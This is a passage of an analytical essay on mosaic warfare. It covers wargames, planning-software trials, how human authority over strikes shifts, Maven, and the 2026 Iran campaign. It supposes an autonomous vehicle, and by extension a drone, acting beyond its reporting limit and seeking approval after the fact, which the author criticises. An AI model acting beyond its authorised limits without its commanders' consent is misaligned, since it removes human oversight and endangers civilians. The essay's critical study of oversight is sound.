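Two other sets of wargames did use people to play the enemy. *Small and Scalable are Beautiful* (Jensen and Paschkewitz, 2019), an article for the website War on the Rocks, describes them along with the CSBA games. The article does not independently confirm the CSBA results, because Paschkewitz managed the CSBA study for DARPA.

In one set, students at Marine Corps University played 12 games in which a force outnumbered five to one had to delay an enemy brigade until help arrived. They played six games with a conventional Marine battalion that had a few aircraft, and six with a mosaic force of comparable combat power, half of whose systems were uncrewed. The mosaic players used drones to find, jam and repeatedly attack the enemy's most valuable equipment, and each time the enemy formation broke into smaller, less connected groups. Jensen and Paschkewitz do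 not say how the conventional games ended, so it is hard to know how much difference the mosaic force made.

The other set was a tournament of 30 one-hour games in a simulated city. Teams of two to five officers raced to seize important ground, with an automated planning aid from a DARPA programme that Paschkewitz led. Adding more uncrewed systems and equipment for managing radio emissions tended to overwhelm these small teams. Most players struggled even with a simplified display of the radio spectrum. Those who could not use the new equipment went back to conventional tactics and suffered heavy losses fighting for buildings. The successful teams usually included a specialist in communications or electronic warfare.

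This is probably the most useful warning from the games, because the CSBA design would put mosaic forces under very junior leaders with hardly any staff. The software might spare them from planning every movement, but they would still need to understand the plan.

The tournament also gave some evidence on whether a mosaic force can confuse an enemy, which the scripted games could not test. Copying a headquarters' radio traffic worked well as a deception. But several teams found that elaborate decoys depended on an enemy who could read the radio spectrum and report it accurately, because an opponent who never noticed the false signals carried on as before.

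Jensen and Paschkewitz open their article with an imagined raid in which Marines download data that help their drones recognise the target and ignore decoys and civilians. This is a safeguard because it stops the drones from choosing civilians as targets. But it does not give the planner the number of people near the target the drones choose, which the deduction in the radar example would need.

Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue (2021) studied the division of forces mathematically, without the software, in *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game*. In a Blotto game, two players divide their forces among several battlefields without seeing each other's choice, and whoever sends the larger force to a battlefield wins it.

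An invented example shows why smaller units can help. Suppose red and blue each have six units to divide among three battlefields, but red must keep its units in two blocks of three. Blue sends four units to one battlefield, picked at random, and one to each of the others. If red puts its blocks on two different battlefields, blue wins two of the three unless its group of four lands on the empty one, so blue wins overall two times in three. If red puts both blocks on the same battlefield, blue always wins the other two.

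Grana and colleagues found that this advantage shrinks as the forces grow, presumably because a player with many blocks can spread them almost as evenly as single units. The advantage persisted for forces of any size when there were several kinds of capability and their effects differed between battlefields. This result supports the claim that small units give a commander useful choices, at least in a simple game, and it does not depend on how well the Controller worked.

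### Trials of working planning software

The US Air Force has since tested planning software on realistic problems in three 2025 trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second, human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans for striking a set of targets, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. But some of the software's plans would not have worked, as Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the trials, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and a reviewer needs more expertise to catch them than to catch an absurd plan.

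The Department of War (the Pentagon) gave a more favourable account of the same trial. It said the software was as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. Both accounts may be right, since human planners also make mistakes.

*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force article by Henley, reports that people in the third trial typically took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and only 48 percent of those plans were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable. Because this compares the best program with typical human performance, the average gap was probably smaller. Still, Breaking Defense (2026) notes that at least one program was both faster than the people and less prone to error. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed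 in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that another Air Force test also produced faster decisions.

Speed also makes the plans harder to review. In the second trial, two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A program would have to pick the few that a commander saw.

Claude told reporters that the quality of the plans depended on whether programmers had included "all the right factors". According to Henley, the software in the third trial considered risk, fuel, time limits, the make-up of the force and the routes. The organisers added weather effects by hand because the simulation could not fully include them. Civilians are not on Henley's list, although "risk" might cover some harm to them. If it did not, a plan like the missile strike on the hill could count as viable and tactically valid even if nobody had considered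 the town below.

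## How decision-making authority moves

A strike on the radar above the port town involves at least seven decisions, though the commander who picks the plan seems to make only one. Somebody must set the goal, define the permitted targets, identify this object as one of them, choose a weapon, accept the expected harm to civilians, release the weapon, and decide whether to call off the strike.

The table compares who would make each decision in three situations. The last column assumes that jamming has cut the drones off from everyone after launch. Rules of engagement, in the second row, are a military's orders about when and against whom its units may use force. The two mosaic columns are partly interpretation, because Clark and colleagues write that units would operate autonomously once they have their tasks, which could mean anything from choosing a route to firing a weapon.

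| Decision | Crewed aircraft | Mosaic force with good communications | Mosaic units that have lost contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Senior commander | Whichever commander has the units, following guidance from superiors | Fixed in the last order received |
| Defining permitted targets | Senior commanders and their lawyers, through rules of engagement | The same people, plus any limits the commander adds | Fixed in the order and the software's settings |
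| Identifying this target | Planners, then the crew | Sensors and software, perhaps with a person checking | The unit's own sensors and software |
| Choosing the weapon | Planners, then the crew from what is on board | Software proposes, and the commander picks a plan | Fixed in the plan, unless the software may substitute another unit |
| Accepting the expected harm | The commander who approves the strike, or the crew if the target appears during the flight | The commander, when approving the whole plan | The same commander, using an estimate that may be hours old |
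| Releasing the weapon | The crew | A person or the unit, depending on the order | The unit, if the order allows it |
| Calling it off | The crew, or a commander by radio | The commander by radio, or the unit under preset conditions | The unit, under preset conditions only |

An aircraft's crew can identify a target, notice a bus beside it and hold fire within seconds, because the same people do all three. Once a mosaic unit loses contact, the person who judged the expected harm acceptable can no longer see the target, and the unit can only apply the limits it was given to what its sensors detect. Crewed aircraft don't always do better, because a pilot may be looking at a blurred image of a target miles away and cannot call back a bomb after releasing it.

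### Down to whoever is in radio contact

Militaries usually decide on a chain of command and then build a network to serve it. Clark and colleagues think the Pentagon's networks have failed partly because they had to support a command structure chosen in advance, which may require more communications than anyone can build or afford. Their alternative, context-centric command, control and communications (C3), adapts the chain of command to the available network. Its software weighs bandwidth, range and delay when it matches units to commanders.

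Suppose a colonel commands sixty drones around a port, and jamming splits them into three groups. The software would turn each group into a cell under an officer who can still communicate with it, perhaps a lieutenant on a patrol boat. It would keep related tasks in the same cell, because two commanders who cannot talk to each other might set conflicting priorities.

Radio contact is an odd basis for choosing who makes decisions about a town, because the lieutenant may know the harbour less well than the colonel's staff and may not have their latest information about which buildings are full of people. The cells would share data whenever they could, but the strike might happen before they had the chance.

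Western armies already use mission command, in which a superior explains the goal and the limits, and subordinates decide how to reach the goal. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, trace the idea back about 150 years to the Prussian army. In US Army doctrine, according to *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, the superior's intent serves as a guardrail, and everyone from squad leaders to senior officers is expected to be competent and to share an ethos.

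Clark and colleagues doubt that this is enough for a mosaic force. A junior leader with no planning staff might decide badly, so they would supply software to do the staff's work. The lieutenant would then have a different kind of authority from the one mission command normally gives. A Prussian captain worked out for himself how to take the bridge, whereas the lieutenant would choose among methods that a program had worked out, and in the wargames could not have written another.

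### Earlier, into orders and settings

A drone that may lose contact has to carry its instructions, so people must make many of the decisions before the fight. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes the stages that Australia set out for autonomous weapons in 2019. Law and policy limit what engineers may design, and testers and legal reviewers then certify the weapon. The government and the military choose which weapons to use and set their operating limits. The government must also approve the deployment before anyone issues targeting permissions and rules of engagement for the operation.

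By the time an officer types an order, many other people have limited what it can do. This has an advantage, because lawyers and engineers can spend weeks on a question that a lieutenant would have to settle in seconds. But they have to answer it without knowing who will be near the target.

### Into the software that draws up the options

Clark and colleagues distinguish their control software from a more general AI that would choose its own tasks, write its own orders and approve its own plans. Their software does none of these things, so the commander keeps formal authority, though it is harder to say how much practical authority remains.

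Suppose the dock workers below the radar finish their shift at 04:30. The order sets a 04:00 deadline, so every plan the software produces schedules the strike before then. The commander chooses freely among three plans and never considers waiting another hour. A human planner with the same order might have asked whether the deadline could move.

In a statement to international talks, the United States said that an operator who reflexively approves whatever strikes a weapon system recommends "would be exercising little, if any, judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). It also argued that automation can put human judgment into practice, which is true if people have built that judgment into the system beforehand.

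Gurashi and Corvino (2025), in *Digital technologies and Mosaic warfare*, describe Mosaic warfare as a move from a rigid hierarchy to more distributed military power. They also conclude that people could not manage such a force without AI. That dependence could concentrate power again. Twenty lieutenants may each command a cell, but if they all use the same program, a weighting that a few engineers chose affects the options in all twenty cells, and a chart of the chain of command would not show that influence.

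### Generals who can watch the battle

Better communications have often moved authority up the chain of command. *Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009) begins its history of this shift with the Crimean War of 1853–56, when the telegraph let generals in England send daily plans to the front. Hitler later used radio to give detailed orders to individual units in the east, bypassing his army's command staff. In 1975, during the American attempt to rescue the cargo ship *Mayaguez*, the commander on the scene received so much advice from Washington that he eventually turned his radios off.

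Live drone video took this further in Iraq and Afghanistan. One four-star general told Singer proudly that he had watched a compound for two hours, ordered a strike on it and even chosen the size of the bomb. Another general, watching from Baghdad, told a special forces captain where to put individual soldiers.

The four-star general had a serious reason to get involved, since he would have to answer for any civilian deaths. Two hours of watching is also more attention than most targets in a fast mosaic operation could get. But his reasoning about civilians was thin. He decided that anyone living in the compound must know fighters were using it, but that assumption gave no estimate of how many people were inside.

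Live video did not always help commanders understand a battle, either. In Afghanistan in 2002, American commanders watched al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain and took them for Americans, because the plan had put Americans there. Central approval could also be slow. An Air Force officer complained to Singer that information that could have saved lives had sat in somebody's e-mail queue for six hours. Singer relies heavily on interviews and striking stories, so his article is good evidence that senior officers meddled, but not of how often they did or how often they prevented a mistake.

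Singer also describes authority moving down the ranks. A young corporal can now call in air strikes that a colonel would once have directed. Charles Krulak, a Marine general, called this idea the "strategic corporal". The same technology can therefore move authority up or down, depending on who has the connection and how willing senior officers are to let their subordinates decide.

The war in Ukraine has renewed the temptation for senior commanders to intervene in their subordinates' decisions. In the Modern War Institute's *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield. They Have Not Solved the Command Problem*, Roger McDermott argues that a brigade commander can now watch events that once only a junior officer on the ground would have seen. An icon on the commander's screen shows where a company is, but not whether its leader has slept in two days. However, McDermott cites no specific case from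 Ukraine and takes his detailed examples from a Russian regiment in 1915.

Mosaic warfare would not remove this temptation, because the colonel can see every cell and overrule the lieutenants whenever the network works. If it fails, the lieutenants must suddenly decide for themselves, perhaps after months in which a superior made the difficult choices. One former drone squadron commander worried about this, telling Singer that officers who grow up deferring to distant generals will lack experience when their own turn comes.

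### Units acting on their own

Aleksandr Svechin, who commanded that regiment in 1915, received an order to stay forward and support a neighbouring corps. By the time it arrived, the situation had changed and his troops had been withdrawing for hours. Headquarters reprimanded him anyway, although his division commander privately agreed with what he had done. When communications failed again during another withdrawal that month, his battalion commanders organised the retreat so well that he mostly watched, and the regiment reached its new position in good order.

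Delegation worked there because Svechin had capable subordinates who understood the purpose of the retreat and could see what was happening around them. Mistakes are also less likely to harm civilians in a retreat than in an attack.

Iran has its own "mosaic defence", which relies on human commanders. In the first days of its 2026 war with the United States and Israel, drones hit the Omani port of Duqm. One struck housing for foreign workers and injured one person, according to The Jerusalem Post. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the attack was "not our choice". According to The Week's *Has Iran's elite force split up?* (2026), he said isolated units were acting on general instructions they had received in advance.

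President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised to Iran's neighbours on 7 March, Fortune (2026) reported. He said the armed forces had lost their commanders and acted on their own initiative, and he promised the attacks would stop. It was unclear whether anyone could enforce that promise, according to The National's *Iran's president says forces ordered to stop Gulf attacks* (2026).

Leaders who want to avoid blame have a reason to say that they lost control, so these statements should be treated with some caution. Iran's General Staff denied attacking Oman, in a statement carried by Message of Wisdom's *Iran denies attacks on Oman as it warns of US-Israeli 'false-flag' ops* (2026). Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (2026) argues that Iran hit four Gulf states within hours because it had planned to. If so, commanders may have followed their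 instructions. But the decision to attack would still have come before the fighting, and an isolated unit would find it just as hard to learn that its leaders had changed their minds.

Isolation may also have made Iranian units less effective. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report* (2026) suggested that they were struggling to coordinate large attacks on 1 March, although American and Israeli strikes had damaged their ability to fire.

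### The case for meaningful human command

Much of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns "meaningful human control", a phrase with no agreed definition. Devitt reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants people to supervise such weapons and be able to intervene and switch them off in time. Hepworth and colleagues, writing in April 2026, similarly understand control as direct oversight by an operator who can step in.

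They think this standard is poorly suited to war. It needs a steady radio link, which an enemy can jam, and waiting for a person gives up the speed that made automation attractive. They would replace it with "meaningful human command", in which a person sets the intent, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine decides how to act within them. Armies already assign responsibility through command, so the change would fit existing practice.

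This disagreement is partly about terminology. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from indirect control, which comes from designing and testing a machine so that people can rely on it. Much of what Hepworth and colleagues call command would count as indirect control. The substantive disagreement is over whether a person must still be able to stop the weapon after launch.

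Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their model with a fictional robot vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put staying hidden before speed, and to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. Dust slows the vehicle, which adds 2 or 3 percent, so it continues. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but it doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour. The commander approves the detour while the vehicle is on it.

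The detour was probably the right choice, since the soldier needed surgery quickly. But Hepworth and colleagues want to apply the model to all military AI, and the same behaviour would be alarming in a weapon. Suppose a drone finds forty people beside the radar when its order allows for three expected casualties, and it cannot contact anyone. It should not attack first and seek approval afterwards. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, since replaced, had a better default. Firlej and Taeihagh explain that a weapon that could not complete an attack as its operators intended was supposed to stop or ask a person.

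The story is also weak evidence that machines can take part in mission command, because Hepworth and colleagues invented the vehicle's ability to understand its orders. They still use the story to revise a 2020 assessment by the researcher R. J. Bunker, who had answered "yes and no" when asking whether machines could meet several principles of mission command. They change four of these answers to "yes", two of them with qualifications. They do accept that trust can run only one way, because a machine cannot trust its commander.

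### Advance control directives

Devitt had earlier used the phrase "meaningful human command" for a scheme that gives the machine less room for interpretation. A commander would write an advance control directive recording what an autonomous system may do while it is out of contact. The idea comes from medicine, where patients can write an advance care directive listing the treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves.

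The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and people who have experience of similar operations. They would run simulations at a speed that people can follow, slowing down a system that reacts in milliseconds and speeding up one that spends weeks crossing an ocean. The signed directive would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the conditions it can work in, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for each function. It would also specify what the machine must record, so that investigators could later compare what it did with what it was permitted to do.

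A directive might allow the drone to attack only the radar, between 02:00 and 04:00, in clear weather, and require it to stop if it detects more than three people within 200 metres. That is much more specific than "disable the radar by 04:00". Devitt expects machines to need more detailed orders than people do, because a human subordinate can fill in what an order leaves out.

Devitt acknowledges that care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but that there is a lot of evidence they often fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Illnesses change quickly, and few conversations cover enough of the possibilities. Military plans have the same weakness. Devitt cites the Falklands War battle of Goose Green, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British.

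Devitt replies that a machine is easier to restrict than a patient's illness. A commander could authorise only the functions that people can plan for, and the machine would not change its mind about the agreement. This is reassuring if the directive is complete, but if it isn't, the machine would carry on where a soldier might notice that something is wrong and refuse to fire.

The medical comparison also fails on who bears the risk and who is present. Patients make decisions about their own bodies, but the civilians below the hill never agreed to anything. A doctor or relative also normally reads a patient's directive at the bedside, where they can see how the patient is doing, while nobody is beside a drone that has lost contact. Devitt answers the objection that commanders do not risk their own lives by arguing that they still face legal responsibility and psychological harm. Civilians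 still have no say in the decision, even if those consequences give commanders a reason to take care.

### When civilians arrive after the order

Suppose the commander signs the radar directive at 22:00. At 03:30 a delayed ferry docks, and forty passengers start walking up the road under the hill. A drone with the stopping rule and a camera that can recognise people in the dark would turn away. If nobody had written the rule, the drone would attack. It would also attack if it had the rule but its only sensor homed in on radar signals, because such a sensor cannot detect pedestrians.

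The camera might also be only 60 percent sure that the shapes on the road are people. Whether the drone attacks then depends on a threshold that somebody chose beforehand. A cautious threshold would protect more passengers, but an enemy who learned of it could put heated dummies beside every radar. Devitt describes a similar trick, in which cardboard cut-outs fool a sensor looking for trucks. If dummies kept stopping attacks, commanders would be under pressure to make the threshold less cautious, and the drone might then attack real people.

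Giving each directive an expiry time would help, because in any fast-changing place the risk that a directive is out of date grows with time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each hour brings a 5 percent chance of an important change that the directive doesn't cover. After one hour, 5 percent of directives would be out of date. After six hours, 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent, would be. If a force launched twenty strikes on six-hour-old directives, about five would rely on outdated information about the target.

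The expiry time also has a drawback. Under a one-hour limit, drones that lost contact at 22:30 would have to give up at 23:00 and leave the radar working. A commander might accept that for a radar but not for a missile launcher that was about to fire on a city. The directive should set the expiry time, and whoever chooses it needs to understand both the town and the mission.

Directives also have to cover what a machine should do when it isn't attacking anything. Devitt argues that commanders must take responsibility for inaction too, and asks whether an uncrewed vessel that passes a stranded boat should stop to help, even if this reveals its position. A human captain would recognise the problem immediately, but the vessel would need an instruction that someone had thought to include.

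### Allies with different rules

In a coalition, the sensor, the commander and the weapon in one kill chain may belong to different countries. Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare* presents an open research question from US Air Force headquarters about how a force that keeps recombining its parts could follow several sets of national rules, and how allies could come to trust one another's autonomous systems.

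The number of chains left when an ally refuses a strike depends on what it withholds. The invented force described earlier has four sensors, three control nodes and five weapons, which can form 60 chains. Suppose an ally owns two of the sensors, one control node and two of the weapons, and its rules forbid the radar strike because of the town. If the ally refuses to take part in any way, 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 chains remain. If it withholds only its weapons, 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 remain, but its cameras may then guide an attack that its own forces are not allowed to make.

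Control software could make this worse without anyone intending it. A program that searches for the highest-scoring plan the rules permit would tend to pass difficult strikes to the country with the loosest rules. The coalition could prevent this by holding the whole chain to the strictest rule of any contributor, which would protect civilians best but leave the fewest options. A unit that had lost contact would not receive any later change to the rule, whichever one the allies chose.

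Countries that claim to use mission command may mean different things by it. Hepworth and colleagues compare the principles of mission command listed by NATO, Australia, the United States, Britain, New Zealand and Canada, and no principle appears on all six lists. Some of the differences are probably only in wording, but a machine would need a precise version of the principles.

Under context-centric C3, an allied drone that loses contact with its own headquarters might pass to an American lieutenant who can still reach it, and it is not obvious whose rules would then apply. Air University asks what gives an autonomous system a nationality, and cites a thesis by Lars Okmark, who found that maritime law has no clear answer for ships without a crew. The ally may have lent the drone on condition that one of its officers approves every strike. The lieutenant's software would have to store that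 condition and keep the drone from firing while the officer was out of reach, even if the drone was the only armed unit nearby.

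## Which parts are in use in 2026

Several of the parts a mosaic force would need are already in service, but no armed force has publicly shown software that could hand that allied drone to a new commander mid-battle and still keep to its owner's conditions. The table shows how far each part had come by December 2026.

| Part of the concept | Status | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data from many sensors | In service | Maven in the United States, Delta in Ukraine |
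| Software that nominates targets | In service, with people checking | Maven |
| Matching weapons to targets | In service as suggestions to a person; faster planners in trials | Maven, Ukraine's GIS Arta, the Air Force's DASH trials |
| Drones that coordinate among themselves | Small groups in combat, larger ones in trials | Ukrainian three-drone teams |
| Recombining a force during a fight | Partly demonstrated in exercises, otherwise proposed | The Air Force's 2020 demonstration |

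Software that helps people decide has come much further than machines that reorganise themselves.

### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir soon took over. Officers now use a map-based program called the Maven Smart System. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has since added more. The sources include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents.

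A strike on the radar above the port town might begin with a satellite image of the hill, in which a computer-vision model draws a yellow box around the radar. An analyst would check the label. A user would then select the radar as a target, and an algorithm would rank the aircraft and missiles that could hit it. The user would compare their distance, their fuel and the time they would need, pick one, order the strike and watch the result through other sensors.

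People therefore approve twice, once when they confirm what the object is and again when they choose a weapon and order the strike. Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets (Reuters, *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, Free Malaysia Today, 2026). This makes Maven a decision-support system, which informs or recommends a strike but does not fire.

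CSIS writes that the same screen can show where civilians live. But the criteria in the Pentagon's public demonstrations are time, distance and fuel, which leaves a gap like the one in the wargames' figure of merit. This is only weak evidence of a gap in the real system, which may include things that a demonstration leaves out.

Much of Maven's value comes from putting every step in one place. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff used to move detections by hand through eight or nine systems. Croxton (2026) puts the number at six to ten in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, recalled that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. In Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a celebrated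 targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. CSIS does not compare how many mistakes the two cells made.

Maven also includes language models, which answer analysts' questions, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help to develop courses of action. This feature is the closest to the control software in the CSBA study, although an analyst asks for suggestions and units don't submit bids. Anthropic supplied the model, Claude. In 2026 the company refused to give up contract terms that restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged the label in court. People can therefore also use a supplier's contract to limit a weapon system long before an officer types an order, but a government can press for those limits to be removed.

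On 9 March 2026, nine days after the war with Iran began, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote to Pentagon leaders that Maven would become a programme of record, an approved programme with its own place in the budget. He expected the change to take effect by the end of September. On 22 September, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) still described this as a deadline. Feinberg also moved oversight of Maven to Stanley's office and made the Army responsible for future contracts. The parts of the letter that Reuters reported do not change who approves a strike.

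Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US combatant command was using Maven by March. At the conference Harper covered, a Pentagon official said the number of users had risen from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. The official listed the National Guard Bureau among the new customers, so many of these users presumably never choose a target.

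### The strikes on Iran

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the first total two days later, at a briefing transcribed in the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. Two editions of U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) give later totals, and the last figure in the table comes from Stanley's remarks to Harper's conference. The daily averages are rough because most of the totals are rounded.

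| Time since the start | Targets struck, in total | Average per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 13 days | About 6,000 | About 420 |
| 29 days | More than 11,000 | About 310 |
| 38 days | 13,000 | About 220 |

Cooper (2026), the admiral in charge of Central Command, told the Senate in *Statement for the Record* that there had been over 13,500 strikes in those 38 days. Both of the widely reported figures, for the first day and for the whole campaign, therefore have official backing. The two figures measure slightly different things, since forces may strike one target several times. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total at 13,000 after one month, which is higher than the official count at that point. U.S. Central Command reported more than 11,000 combat flights in the first 29 days, but Cooper reported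 more than 10,200 sorties in 38, presumably because they used different definitions.

Maven's contribution to this is harder to measure. CSIS describes the first day's total as ten times what the military could have managed before Maven. But Caine said planners had worked on this set of targets for months, and in some cases years. The first wave also included more than 100 aircraft and missiles launched from ships and the ground, and a faster target list would have achieved little without them. The falling daily average fits a campaign that began with a prepared list, although a shortage of weapons or a change in priorities could also explain it. The first day is good evidence that the military can manage a huge attack with this software, but much weaker evidence that the software can find a thousand new targets in a day.

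These totals don't show whether the targets were the right ones. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported that a strike on a school had cast doubt on the Pentagon's AI targeting plans by late March. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

Most of the weapons were conventional. Central Command's list includes three types of heavy bomber, the F-15, F-16, F-18, F-22 and F-35 fighters, and Patriot missile batteries. The main exception was LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone that American engineers copied from Iran's Shahed-136. *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (Simkins, 2026) reports its debut on the first day. Cooper said that such drones achieve the same effect as the usual weapons at roughly a tenth of the cost. Low cost is part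 of the mosaic idea, but a one-way attack drone is more like a cheap cruise missile than a tile that can change roles.

Maven in Iran was a decision-support system that supplied targets mostly to conventional aircraft and missiles. It is one component of mosaic warfare, not a mosaic force. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal from the campaign about how people check targets that software has nominated, but much less about how they would supervise units that have lost contact or a plan that software rearranges partway through.

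The campaign came closest to a kill web in defence. Cooper reports that American and partner forces intercepted more than 6,000 attack drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles through a shared regional network. Partner countries supplied most of the staff for a joint operations cell in Qatar, which connected their national air defence centres. Teams of American soldiers also worked inside partners' Patriot units, where they helped warnings arrive in time and made sure the batteries' firing rules did not conflict. Cooper built this network and has reason to praise it, but the number of interceptions is impressive. However, people did much of the connecting and the countries had practised the arrangement for years, whereas a full kill web would let machines from forces that had never worked together find each other during a battle.

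Fast strikes did not end the war. The DoD Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) records a ceasefire on 7 April and continuing hostilities at the end of June. By then the Pentagon had put the cost at $33.4 billion, two thirds of it for munitions. In late November, O'Connor reported that Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. His criticism also applies to decision-centric warfare, which treats speed as a main measure of success, although the war did not test the whole theory. Stanley worried about whether the supply chain could support strikes at this rate for months or years.

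### Joining up the services

The Pentagon began work on joint all-domain command and control in 2019 and later added "combined" to the name to include allies. Stanley's office describes the effort as a series of connected capabilities rather than a single system. Maven is becoming the centre of the effort. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, another battle-management program.

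The Pentagon has faced obstacles besides money. According to CSIS's summary, an April 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the work and had not set concrete goals for tracking progress. The services were duplicating one another's efforts, restrictive rules hindered data sharing, and the services knew too little about what earlier experiments had taught. That lack of knowledge would be a problem for mosaic warfare, because commanders would need to know which combinations of units had worked before.

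The Air Force's 2020 demonstration, in which software recommended units and translated messages between them, is still the clearest American example of combining units in new ways on demand. The 2025 DASH trials tested faster planning. Neither shows that a force can keep recombining while an enemy jams its radios and shoots down parts of it.

### From Replicator to a drone command

A mosaic force also needs many machines. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. It missed that goal (DefenseScoop, 2025). Responsible Statecraft, citing the Congressional Research Service, puts the total in the hundreds, and also mentions reports of glitches and trouble integrating the systems. The integration trouble matters more for mosaic warfare than the shortfall, because it is easier to build more drones than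 to make different kinds work together.

The Pentagon moved the whole portfolio to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group within Special Operations Command, according to The Washington Times (2025). The group's original 2026 budget was $225.9 million. In May, Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) described an investment more than two hundred times as large.

Larger deliveries followed. The Pentagon announced in November 2026 that it had sent Central Command more than 25,000 uncrewed and counter-drone systems that year, for about $782 million. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that more than 24,000 of these were equipment for defending against drones, while only about 1,300 were one-way attack drones and about 100 were uncrewed boats and submarines. Separately, Harper (2026)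 reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of a competition.

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service is to set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command does not exist yet, but a memo of 30 November calls for a first working version by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

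Congress must authorise a new command of this rank. The memo's two signatories add that Hegseth could delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act. They describe the mission mostly as building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and making the enemy spend more than the United States does. This would supply the individual systems for mosaic warfare, but somebody would still have to write the software that combines them and decide what limits to place on it.

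### Ukraine and China

Ukraine has gone further than the United States in fighting with many cheap, separate parts. Its Delta system puts reports from drones, satellites and people on a shared digital map. Another program, GIS Arta, helps assign targets to artillery within range. Journalists have nicknamed it "Uber for artillery", and Clark and colleagues made the same comparison for their control software. A drone crew may find a vehicle and a gun from a different unit may hit it, and the next target may involve a different crew and gun.

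People do most of this recombining, by map, radio and text message, and most attack drones still have their own pilot. Because of heavy jamming, Ukraine and Russia both steer some drones through long fibre-optic cables. An enemy cannot jam the cable, but it ties the drone to one operator, which is the opposite of what mosaic warfare calls for. By 2025, some Ukrainian units were instead using software from the company Swarmer to fly small teams of drones in combat, typically one that scouts and two that carry bombs. The two with bombs decide between themselves which should attack and when. These teams are still far smaller than a force of hundreds.

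Ukraine's experience supports the claim that separate sensors and weapons can work well together under attack, but it is less useful for judging a war over Taiwan. Ukrainian crews often fight for months along the same stretch of front, close to their supplies, whereas American units would have to cross an ocean and might never have worked together.

Chinese military thinkers have a related concept, which the Pentagon described to Congress in 2022 as "multi-domain precision warfare". It would use networked data and AI to find weak points in an opponent's system and then combine forces from several services to strike them. CNA found that Chinese writers use American concepts as a benchmark, so the resemblance to mosaic warfare is not independent evidence that the idea is sound. The aims also differ somewhat, as mosaic warfare puts great weight on confusing enemy commanders, while the Chinese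 concept concentrates on finding and breaking the connections that an opponent depends on. Both concepts describe how a military would like to fight, and neither is proof of a working force.

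## How one person supervises many machines

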